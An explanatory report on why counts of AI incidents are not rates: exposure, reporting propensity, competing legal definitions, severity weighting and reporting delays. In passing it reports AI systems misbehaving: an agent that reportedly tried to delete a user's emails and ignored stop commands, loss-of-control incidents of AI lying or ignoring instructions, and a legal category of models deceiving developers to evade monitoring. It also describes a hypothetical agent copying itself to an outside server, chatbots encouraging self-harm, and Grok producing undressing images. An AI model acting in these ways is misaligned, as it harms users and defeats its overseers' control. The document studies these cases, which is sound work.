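# Measuring AI incident rates relative to usage

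## Why a count of AI incidents is not a rate

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. For example, a self-driving car hits a cyclist, a chatbot encourages a user to hurt themselves, or a fraudster clones a voice and empties someone's bank account. Several organisations collect reports of such events and publish how many they find. An incident rate divides the number of incidents by the amount of AI use in which they could have happened, giving a figure such as incidents per million conversations or per million miles driven. A rate is needed to tell whether AI systems are getting safer, but most of the published figures are counts.

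The AI Incident Database is a public archive, opened in 2020, whose editors review submitted cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the database's yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022, then rose to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate advanced AI, starts from the 149 incidents in 2023, from which the total grew by a factor of 2.4 in two years. The paper treats increases like this as a sign of "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity".

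A rise in the number of recorded incidents does not establish that AI systems are misbehaving more often per use. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, logged more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure. The systems may have become more likely to misbehave, but heavier use or more people reporting what they saw could also explain the increase.

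In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, asks what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems could be failing more often, people could be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or deployment could have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and the count fits all of them equally well. The count lacks a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm, and Santoro concludes that "without a denominator, a numerator is uninterpretable". This is right about trends but a little too strong for counts in general, since even a bare count gives a minimum for the number of harms, and a single well-documented case shows that a kind of harm occurs.

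### The three factors in a count

Santoro's four readings reduce to three quantities, because better detection and better reporting both work by raising the share of incidents that reach the record. The three multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both set out these factors for AI. The two papers share three authors, and Santoro came to the problem by advising the same collaboration, so they and Santoro are closer to one source than to three independent ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separately reaches much the same conclusion from US crash reports on automated vehicles.

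Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which here means the amount of use. The natural unit is the mile for a car, the message or conversation for a chatbot, and the decision about an applicant for hiring software. Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of what an evaluator sets out to measure, not a correction to apply afterwards. Harms per user and harms per message measure different things, and the first can rise while the second falls if each user starts to send more messages.

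The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. People usually mean this rate when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. It depends on a system's users and surroundings as well as its software, so it can change even when the software doesn't. A car that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre will probably have more collisions per mile, and a chatbot that attracts more users in crisis will have more conversations that can go badly.

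Reporting propensity is the probability that an incident ends up in the record. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and report it, and whoever keeps the record has to accept the case. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring medicines already on sale assumes that under-reporting of side effects is substantial, and notes that publicity and the newness of a product both influence how many reports arrive. AI products tend to be new and to get a lot of publicity.

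The identity is true by definition. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure, and reporting propensity is recorded incidents divided by incidents, so multiplying both by exposure gives recorded incidents. The identity assumes that every entry in the record is a real incident and that no incident appears twice. It also works best for one kind of incident at a time. The AI Incident Database includes deepfake scams, car crashes and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Each kind has its own exposure and its own chance of making the news, so the database's yearly total is the sum of a separate product for each kind.

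### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot handles 1 billion conversations in the first period and 3 billion in the second. Its developer improves it between the two periods, so the rate of harm falls from 10 conversations per million to 5. Journalists also take more interest, and the share of harms that reach a public database rises from 1% to 1.2%.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Growth factor |
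|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Harms that happened | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Reporting propensity | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |

The database alone shows an 80% rise in incidents, but the number of people harmed rose by 50%, and the chance that any one conversation does harm fell by half. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any one of them.

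Because the factors multiply, their growth factors do too, and 3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, a rise of 80%. Adding the percentage changes (+200%, −50% and +20%) would wrongly give a rise of 170%, so it is safer to convert each change to a factor and multiply.

The rise from 100 to 180 recorded incidents is not enough to work out how use, safety and the share of harms recorded each changed. Suppose use tripled as before but the developer improved nothing, and the share of harms recorded fell from 1% to 0.6%, perhaps because chatbot failures had stopped being news. The database would again show 180 incidents, but there would have been 30,000 harms. It would also show 180 if use and safety stayed the same and the share recorded rose to 1.8%, even though the number of people harmed had not changed.

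The same reasoning applies to the real totals. If incidents were as likely to be reported in 2025 as in 2023, and if one measure of exposure could serve the whole AI Incident Database, then the average rate rose only if exposure grew by less than a factor of 2.4. Chatbot use grew faster than that. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly a sixfold rise. But neither assumption is safe, so it remains unclear whether the rate rose or fell for the database as a whole.

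### Rate, prevalence and rate ratio

Epidemiologists distinguish several measures that people confuse in everyday language. *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence* (Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts, 2013) defines prevalence as the proportion of a population that has a condition at a point in time or during a period, and a rate as the number of people who develop the condition per unit of time at risk. For AI systems, the amount of use generally replaces time at risk, and prevalence is the share of users, messages or conversations in a period that have a given feature.

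A prevalence means little without its unit and time window. If 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a week, and the only messages about suicide are 20 from one person, the prevalence is 0.1% of users but 0.02% of messages. If a different person sends 20 such messages in each of four weeks, the monthly prevalence among users is 0.4%, even though the weekly prevalence stays at 0.1%.

The feature also need not be a failure by the AI. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure reflects how often ChatGPT faces such conversations, not how often it handles them badly, so Mengesha and colleagues use it to estimate exposure.

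A rate ratio is the rate in one period divided by the rate in another, so that 1 means no change. In the invented example it is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. An outsider who knows the exposure but sees only recorded incidents cannot calculate that number directly. What the outsider can calculate is recorded incidents per billion conversations, which went from 100 to 60, a ratio of 0.6. The gap comes from the reporting factor:

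ratio of recorded rates = true rate ratio × growth factor of reporting propensity

So a denominator removes one of the two unwanted factors but not the other. Santoro's essay is mostly about the first. The second can be just as misleading. If the share of harms recorded had tripled to 3%, the database would hold 450 incidents for the second period, and the recorded rate would have risen by half while the true rate fell by half. For this reason, the FDA distinguishes reporting rates from incidence rates. It recommends that drug companies calculate a reporting rate by dividing reports by estimated patient exposure, but warns that "reporting rates can by no means be considered incidence rates". A reporting propensity that is low but constant cancels out of the ratio. Mengesha and colleagues base much of their method on this, and trust trends more than absolute levels.

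In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile. They built one index of incidents, from sources such as the AI Incident Database, lawsuits and company disclosures, and another of usage. Both indexes start at 1 in 2023. By 2025, incidents had risen to 3.77 and usage to 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage fell to about a fifth of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues read this as evidence that AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of usage.

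By the equation above, the fall reflects the combined effect of the rate and reporting propensity. Reporting alone could explain it only if the chance of an incident being recorded had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level within two years. That seems a lot, but some drop is likely, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of extra media attention in the AI Incident Database. Company disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, since a firm that invests in detection finds more violations. The usage index averages users, spending and tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so a nineteenfold rise in it need not mean nineteen times as many chances for harm. For these reasons, the evidence that the rate fell is stronger than the evidence for how far it fell.

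### Rates, totals and severity

The amount of harm can grow while the rate falls. In the best AI example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. In roughly 2.4 million and 4 million of these, the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The estimated rate fell from 60% to about 33%, a rate ratio of 0.56, while the number of bad conversations grew by two thirds. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve, though three of the twelve were safety tests and three more were composite accounts rather than single cases. The estimates extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the paper's uncertainty model gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that exposure rose while the rate fell.

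A parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot needs the rate, but a health service that has to treat the people harmed needs the total. If use triples, the service may have more people to treat even though the rate has fallen.

Flat counts can mislead too. Abraham and colleagues examined self-driving cars, whose mileage California requires companies to report. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database barely changed, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. They infer that the incidents observed are explained by increased driving rather than increased danger. However, the downward drift is weak evidence of improvement, because if the rate were constant, chance alone would produce a drift at least that large about 27% of the time.

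Neither a rate nor a total measures how severe the incidents were. Abraham and colleagues treat risk as a joint measure of likelihood and severity, and a rate covers only likelihood. If the rate halves while the average incident becomes three times as costly, the expected cost of each use rises by half. Trout and colleagues, whose own index shows the rate falling, also think the worst incidents are getting worse. They compare a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. They add that their ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed. A thousand unrelated errors spread over a year give the same annual rate as a thousand errors in one afternoon caused by a fault in a model that a thousand companies all rely on, but the second case could bankrupt an insurer.

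## Deciding what counts as an incident

Two organisations can agree about everything that happened with an AI system in a given month and still publish different numbers of incidents, because they define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and California and New York have since written another definition into law. A few words in each definition settle whether harm must already have happened, how bad it must be, and how closely it must be tied to the AI.

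### What each definition requires

This report uses the definition of "AI incident" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and use includes deliberate misuse, so a fraudster who uses a cloned voice causes an AI incident even though the software worked as designed.

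An AI hazard "could plausibly lead to" the same harms, so near misses count as hazards. A serious AI incident requires a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is "implicated". This covers unproven allegations and near harm, and "implicated" requires a weaker link to the AI system than "leads to". For example, the database's eighth entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running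 red lights, which the OECD would class as a hazard unless someone came to harm.

The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". Its list resembles the OECD's serious tier, except that the item on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious", so any breach of the relevant laws appears to qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows this to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The guidance covers only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some recruitment and credit-scoring software. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the EU has postponed the rules for such systems until December 2027 or later. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

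California's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), uses the term "critical safety incident" and sets a far higher bar. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
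- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can qualify as an incident without any harm to people or property. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control.

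*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gave New York's RAISE Act the same four categories. The act's text shows that the version legislators first passed was broader. Under that version, a "safety incident" could be a model acting without a user's request, or any unauthorised use of a model, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments to California's bill similarly limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. If an AI agent openly copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, New York's first text could have covered the event, but the current text probably does not. New York made the change before the law took effect. If it had done so a few years later, the official count could have dropped with no change in how AI systems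 behaved.

Providers count policy violations, which are breaches of their own rules. OpenAI, for example, sorts ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm into "desired" and "undesired", as Mengesha and colleagues describe. A grader can judge this from the conversation, without knowing what the user did afterwards. This makes policy violations much easier to count than harms, but the provider being measured writes the rules and can change them.

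### From a request to a harm

Many AI harms come at the end of a chain of events. A user makes a forbidden request, the model produces a violating output, a person sees it, someone acts on it, and someone suffers harm. Researchers can count any of these events as the incident.

In this invented example, users ask a chatbot to write scam emails. Between two periods, the number of requests doubles. A new model is easier to talk into helping, so it complies with 15% of requests instead of 10%. The provider also adds a filter that checks replies before users see them, which cuts the share of scam emails that reach them from 80% to 20%. In both periods, users send 5% of the emails they get from the chatbot, each to one person. The new model writes more persuasively, so the share of sent emails that cost the recipient money rises from 10% to 20%.

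| Link in the chain | Period 1 | Period 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Violating outputs | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Outputs seen by the user | 8,000 | 6,000 | 0.75 |
| Emails sent | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| People who lost money | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

A provider that counts violating outputs would report a tripling, even though its filter stopped most of them. If it counts only the outputs users saw, it can report an improvement while the number of victims rises by half. An early link has large counts and complete logs, but it can stand in for harm only while the shares connecting it to the later links stay constant, and the provider usually can't observe the last two of those shares.

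Wei and Heim use a different sequence of stages. It starts with a "hazard", which is a flaw in the system. When the flaw comes into contact with the outside world, the result is a "situation", which can produce a near miss or a harm. They call only near misses and harms "incidents", so their definition is closer to the AI Incident Database's than to the OECD's.

Some harms don't involve every step in the chain. A car can brake for no reason without anyone having made a forbidden request. Recruitment software can reject an applicant without anyone looking at the output, and an AI agent can delete a company's code without a person carrying out the action.

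### One event under every definition

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot, built on a frontier model, how much of a prescription drug to take. The provider's rules forbid personal dosing advice, but the chatbot names a dose anyway, and it is too high. Her pharmacist might spot the mistake before she takes anything, or she might take the dose, spend two nights in hospital and recover. A local newspaper reports the story in either case.

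| Definition | Pharmacist spots it | Hospital stay | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's policy violation | Yes | Yes | The reply broke a rule |
| OECD hazard | Yes | No, it is now an incident | "could plausibly lead to" |
| OECD incident | No | Yes | "leads to" |
| OECD serious incident | No | Probably | "serious harm", as each jurisdiction reads it |
| AI Incident Database incident | Yes | Yes | "near harm" |
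| EU AI Act serious incident | No | The harm qualifies, but the guidance covers only high-risk systems | Type of system |
| California critical safety incident | No | No | None of the four categories fits |
| New York critical safety incident | No | No | Same categories as California |

The state laws would probably leave this case out even if the woman had died, because neither law defines "loss of control" and bad advice does not obviously qualify.

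The Commission's draft counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm, but excludes harm caused by "wrong, unexpected use". A provider might argue that asking for a dose against its rules is such use, though the draft does include misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. If the chatbot were itself a regulated medical device, the hospital stay would not count under the AI Act, because the Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches for high-risk systems of that kind.

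### How many incidents is one incident?

The number of incidents also depends on the unit counted, which can be an output, an affected user, an event, a root cause or a news story. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped authorities wrongly accuse families of tax fraud. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the scandal, but Paeth and colleagues point out that each family's experience could also be a separate incident. Another entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

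The editors have proposed classing a repeat as a "variant" when it shares its causes, type of harm and AI system with a known incident. This category makes sense for chatbots, where one flaw can produce the same bad answer for thousands of people.

Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and their search shows how much the unit of counting matters. They used a language model to estimate how many harms each matching entry in the AI Incident Database described. They also searched the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, and removed duplicates and general accounts by hand.

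| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Harms assessed in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 |
| OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 |
| Separate cases behind the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Harms in those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the twelve entries account for nearly all of the assessed harms in 2025. One draws on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a study of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. Both describe whole populations, and OpenAI's figure measures exposure, so the assessed total seems to mix exposure with harm. This makes 10,014 doubtful as a minimum, but the problem has little effect on the paper's conclusion.

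The total number of entries in an incident database doesn't show the average number of harms per entry. Dividing entries by usage accurately shows the trend in harms relative to usage only if that average stays constant, and a single entry about a whole population can multiply it by a thousand.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) attributes the surge in sexualised images to an update to Grok and repeats the best-known figure, 6,700 images an hour, as "one estimate".

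The estimate comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, and appeared on 7 January in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh analysed the images that Grok's account posted to X over 24 hours and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, which comes to about 160,000 in a day. A longer reprint, The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), dates the analysis to 5–6 January. The five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour, but that figure is for "AI undressing images", which sounds like a narrower category, so the 85-fold gap may be somewhat inflated. In retelling the estimate, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* moves the analysis to late December and changes "about 6,700" to "as many as 6,700".

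*Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's monitor, puts the total at around 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, 23,000 of them likely to depict minors. That averages roughly 10,400 an hour over the twelve days, about 50% more than Oh found. The two figures cover different periods and may use different criteria, so they needn't conflict. The episode is about 3 million incidents if each image counts as one, but a single incident if we count by root cause. The number of people in the photographs is between the two, and is probably what most readers would want to know.

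AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire. The share fell from about half, in a sample of 20,000 images from the turn of the year, to under 10% by 13–14 January. The drop is good evidence that safeguards on X had some effect, but it doesn't show how many such images remained, and Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit ones. The "minimal attire" label also doesn't show whether the person was real or had consented.

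Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put people in revealing clothes, and X only later blocked altered images of real people dressed that way. Many of these images were therefore acceptable under the rules the software enforced in early January. A count of policy violations could have risen after the change, even as the images became rarer. There was also almost no gap between an output and its audience, because Grok had a built-in distribution system, as Fortune (2026) reported.

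### Disputed causes

Under the Commission's draft, an AI failure counts as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or more likely than not would not have. The cause can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. The AI Incident Database requires only an allegation. When a family sues over a suicide that followed months of conversations with a chatbot, the database's editors can add the case at once, while anyone applying the Commission's test has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot. Paeth and colleagues consider this sometimes unknowable. One classification scheme used with the database marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential", so that analysts can revise it later. Recording alleged and established harms separately in the same way would keep readers from mistaking a rise in lawsuits for a rise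 in proven injuries.

A "more probable than not" test can also give the wrong total, even when the overall effect is clear. Suppose a hospital normally has 10 injuries a year and has 15 after it adopts an AI tool, with nothing else changed and no way to tell the cases apart. The tool caused five injuries, but the chance that it caused any particular one is 5 in 15, or a third, so the test counts none of them. If injuries had risen to 25, the chance would be 15 in 25, or 60%, and the test would count all 25 even though the tool caused only 15.

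### Severity tiers and a weighted index

Most schemes sort incidents into tiers by severity. The OECD, for example, ranks an "AI disaster", which disrupts the functioning of a community or society, above a "serious incident". The cut-offs vary enormously. Under the Commission's draft, damage to property must exceed 5% of the purchase price, whereas California's property threshold is $1 billion. Perset and Aranda allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, but California's threshold applies to a single incident. Two thousand separate AI-assisted frauds of $1 million each could therefore count together as a serious incident under the OECD's scheme, though none would meet California's threshold.

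An index combines the tiers into one number by multiplying the count in each tier by a weight and adding the results. The weights are useful because a simple total counts trivial and serious incidents equally. In the AI Incident Database, for example, an offensive machine translation about the King of Thailand's birthday and an investigation of fatal car crashes each add one to the total. A company judged on such a total has an incentive to fix the easy, trivial problems first.

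The weights are hard to choose. Suppose minor incidents fall from 1,000 to 500 while hospital admissions rise from 10 to 15. If an admission counts as much as 10 minor incidents, the index falls from 1,100 to 650. If it counts as much as 200, the index rises from 3,000 to 3,500. At a weight of 100, the index doesn't change, and no measurement can show whether the correct weight is higher or lower than that.

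Even putting incidents into tiers takes judgement. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and repeated revision reduced but did not eliminate disagreement among the people classifying harms, and that intangible harms were especially hard to confirm. In January 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and their colleagues released a tool that uses a language model to grade the database's incidents by severity, but Booth notes that it has not been fully validated. Weighting deaths heavily also means that one or two rare events can dominate the index.

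An index can also hide opposite trends. Booth reports that entries about malicious use of AI have risen eightfold since 2022, while those about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. An index is still useful to someone who must make a single decision and can defend the weights, such as an insurer pricing a policy. For general publication, separate counts for each tier are better, because readers can apply their own weights to them but cannot recover the counts from an index.

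## How incidents reach public records, and what is lost on the way

However an organisation defines an incident, it can count only the cases that reach it. On 23 February 2026, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and ignored commands to stop. This case was unusually easy to get into the public record because Yue noticed it while it was happening, knew that an AI was responsible, and works on this kind of failure professionally. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) found 112 posts about it on the social network X. Even so, the AI Incident Database took at least two months to add it, as number 1542 in a batch that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) dates to May, June and July.

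### From an event to an entry

Most incidents reach public records less easily. Someone must first notice the harm. One entry in the same batch alleges that a company's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, and applicants who don't know about a score can't complain about it. Someone must then connect the harm with an AI system. Another entry concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023. The allegation that an AI-enabled navigation system contributed to the stroke was added to the database three years later.

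Next, someone has to report the incident publicly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professional developers may have to keep their employers' failures confidential, and that journalists prefer stories that are new or emotional or that involve deaths. A collector then has to find the report. Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, noticed coverage of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election and searched back through the local press. The search produced at least 15 entries, six of them about events in 2025. A chart of entries by country would show a surge in Kosovo partly because of his search. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

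Finally, the collector merges reports of the same event and classifies the result. Mistakes in merging can raise or lower the count, whereas a failure at any earlier step always loses an incident.

The reporting propensity is the product of the shares of incidents that pass each of the earlier steps. In an invented example, people notice half of all incidents, link 40% of those to AI, and publicly report 10% of the ones they link. A database captures half of the reports. The chance that an incident reaches the database is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. If each of the four shares rose by a fifth, that chance would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, so recorded incidents would roughly double with no change in the actual harm.

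### Three public records

Editors review every case in the AI Incident Database, so its contents depend on their judgement, how much time they have, and what they choose to look into.

In the OECD's automated news monitor, software labels each story as an incident, a hazard, complementary information, a beneficial use or unrelated, and the OECD publishes an AI-generated explanation for each label. The software covers far more news than a few editors could read, but some of the explanations are doubtful. The monitor labelled a communications outage an AI incident partly because an AI system was among the services affected, although this does not show that AI caused the outage, and the company denied that it had.

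A third project, the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five taxonomies, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It doesn't collect incidents itself, so it misses any that the database misses, however accurate its classifications are. The update describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers, because people don't routinely check the tracker's classifications by hand.

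| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | Editors and the public | Software that collects news | Nobody: it uses the AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies them | Editors | Software | Language models |
| Latest figures | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 | 435 in one month at the start of 2026 | Same cases as the AI Incident Database |
| Main weakness | Depends on editors' time and interests | Follows the volume of news | Inherits the database's gaps |

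The OECD figure comes from Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which also gives a recent average of more than 300 entries a month. A year at that pace would bring at least 3,600 entries, about ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. The two totals can't be compared directly as counts of incidents, because many OECD entries can describe one case, as Mengesha and colleagues found in their search for suicide and self-harm cases. One entry can also cover many incidents. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry based on press coverage of more than 300 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026.

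The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* mostly reports shares rather than totals. Systems that generate images, video or voices account for around half of reported incidents. The share that reviewers would blame on a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, but the number of such incidents could still have risen. For example, if the share had dropped from 20% of the 233 incidents in 2024 to 15% of the 362 in 2025, the number would have risen from about 47 to 54.

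### Why last year's total keeps growing

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database's figures change continuously, including those for past years. Editors date an incident by when it happened, so a case they add today can raise the total for 2021.

Incidents can enter the record months or years after they happen. The batch from May to July 2026 contains 148 new entries. Of the first 122, only 41 describe events dated within those three months. Another 31 date from earlier in 2026, 37 from 2025 and ten from 2020 to 2024, while three have no date. If Stanford's researchers counted their 362 incidents for 2025 before May 2026, the 37 later additions alone would raise that total by about 10%.

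Late entries also distort comparisons between years, because at any given time the 2024 total has had a year longer to grow than the 2025 total. The 55% rise from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 therefore probably understates the difference between the complete totals. An analyst who compares a complete count for one year with a count taken only a few months after the end of a later year can even mistake a rise for a fall.

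Epidemiologists handle this problem with delay correction, also called nowcasting. They look at how long past cases took to arrive and scale up the recent count:

expected final count = cases recorded so far ÷ share of cases that normally arrive by this point

Suppose a database holds 20 incidents from last month, and editors added 40% of its past incidents within a month. The expected final count is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. But if the editors have since become faster and now add 80% within a month, the correct estimate is 25, half of what the old rate gives. This correction also leaves out incidents that never reach the database, which may be most of those that happened.

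Abraham and colleagues applied such a correction to self-driving cars. They measured an average delay of 170 days between an incident and the news report of it, not counting any time the editors needed. A few very late reports raise that average. The curve they fitted implies that half of the reports appear within about 17 days, while roughly one in six takes more than six months. Since they adjusted only the latest six months, older totals can still grow. Delays also vary by type of incident. In the same paper's study of deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day, so a correction that suits one type could be badly wrong for another.

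### Testing the news against mandatory reports

Researchers usually can't check a news-based record because no complete record exists to compare it with. California is an exception because companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report their mileage, and must also report every collision within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with these collision reports, which they used as the closest available approximation to the truth.

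The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper gives 85 months, but these dates span 74.) The database recorded at most four incidents involving self-driving cars in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Slow reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. Shifting the database's series by up to six months either way produced no statistically significant result, and the best match, a two-month shift, had a correlation of only 0.199.

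The team then tried a coarser test. They sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved:

κ = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

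A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On this test, the news-based record is almost no help in determining which phase the collision record is in.

The records diverge most clearly for Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions, which had run at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But the AI Incident Database recorded slightly more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The increase is too small to rule out chance, but a reader could not have told from the database that Cruise had stopped operating its cars.

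These results slightly understate how well the database agrees with California's record. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in California's record, so they could not have matched. Agreement was still poor in the other 39 months. The labels matched about 13 times, or a third, compared with the roughly one-fifth expected by chance.

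The small number of news stories also limits how high the correlation could have been. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists reported a random 7% of them, the correlation between news reports and collisions would be only about 0.4, because most months would have one report or none. The observed 0.123 is therefore partly a result of having so few stories, and it doesn't prove that journalists choose their stories in a misleading way.

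The two records don't cover quite the same events either. The database's 75 incidents include some with Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires a human to supervise, and one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Many come from outside California's testing programme. This mismatch also affects the rate per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate drifted downward, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.274). It is also hard to interpret because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. Growth in driving outside California could have raised the rate even if no car became more dangerous.

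The study gives a good reason not to use monthly news counts to track ordinary collisions. It doesn't test whether yearly totals pick up large changes, or whether the news captures deaths better than minor damage, as it presumably does. It also doesn't estimate the error for chatbots or hiring software, whose failures leave no wreckage and whose makers had no comparable duty to report them. The error could be larger for these systems because many of the harms happen in private, but there is no mandatory record to check against.

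Abraham and colleagues think experts can still learn from news reports by reading them instead of counting them. From the database's descriptions, they picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, and treated these as the points when the amount of driving changed. This is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history, and a fair test would ask people who didn't.

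### Counting scheming on X

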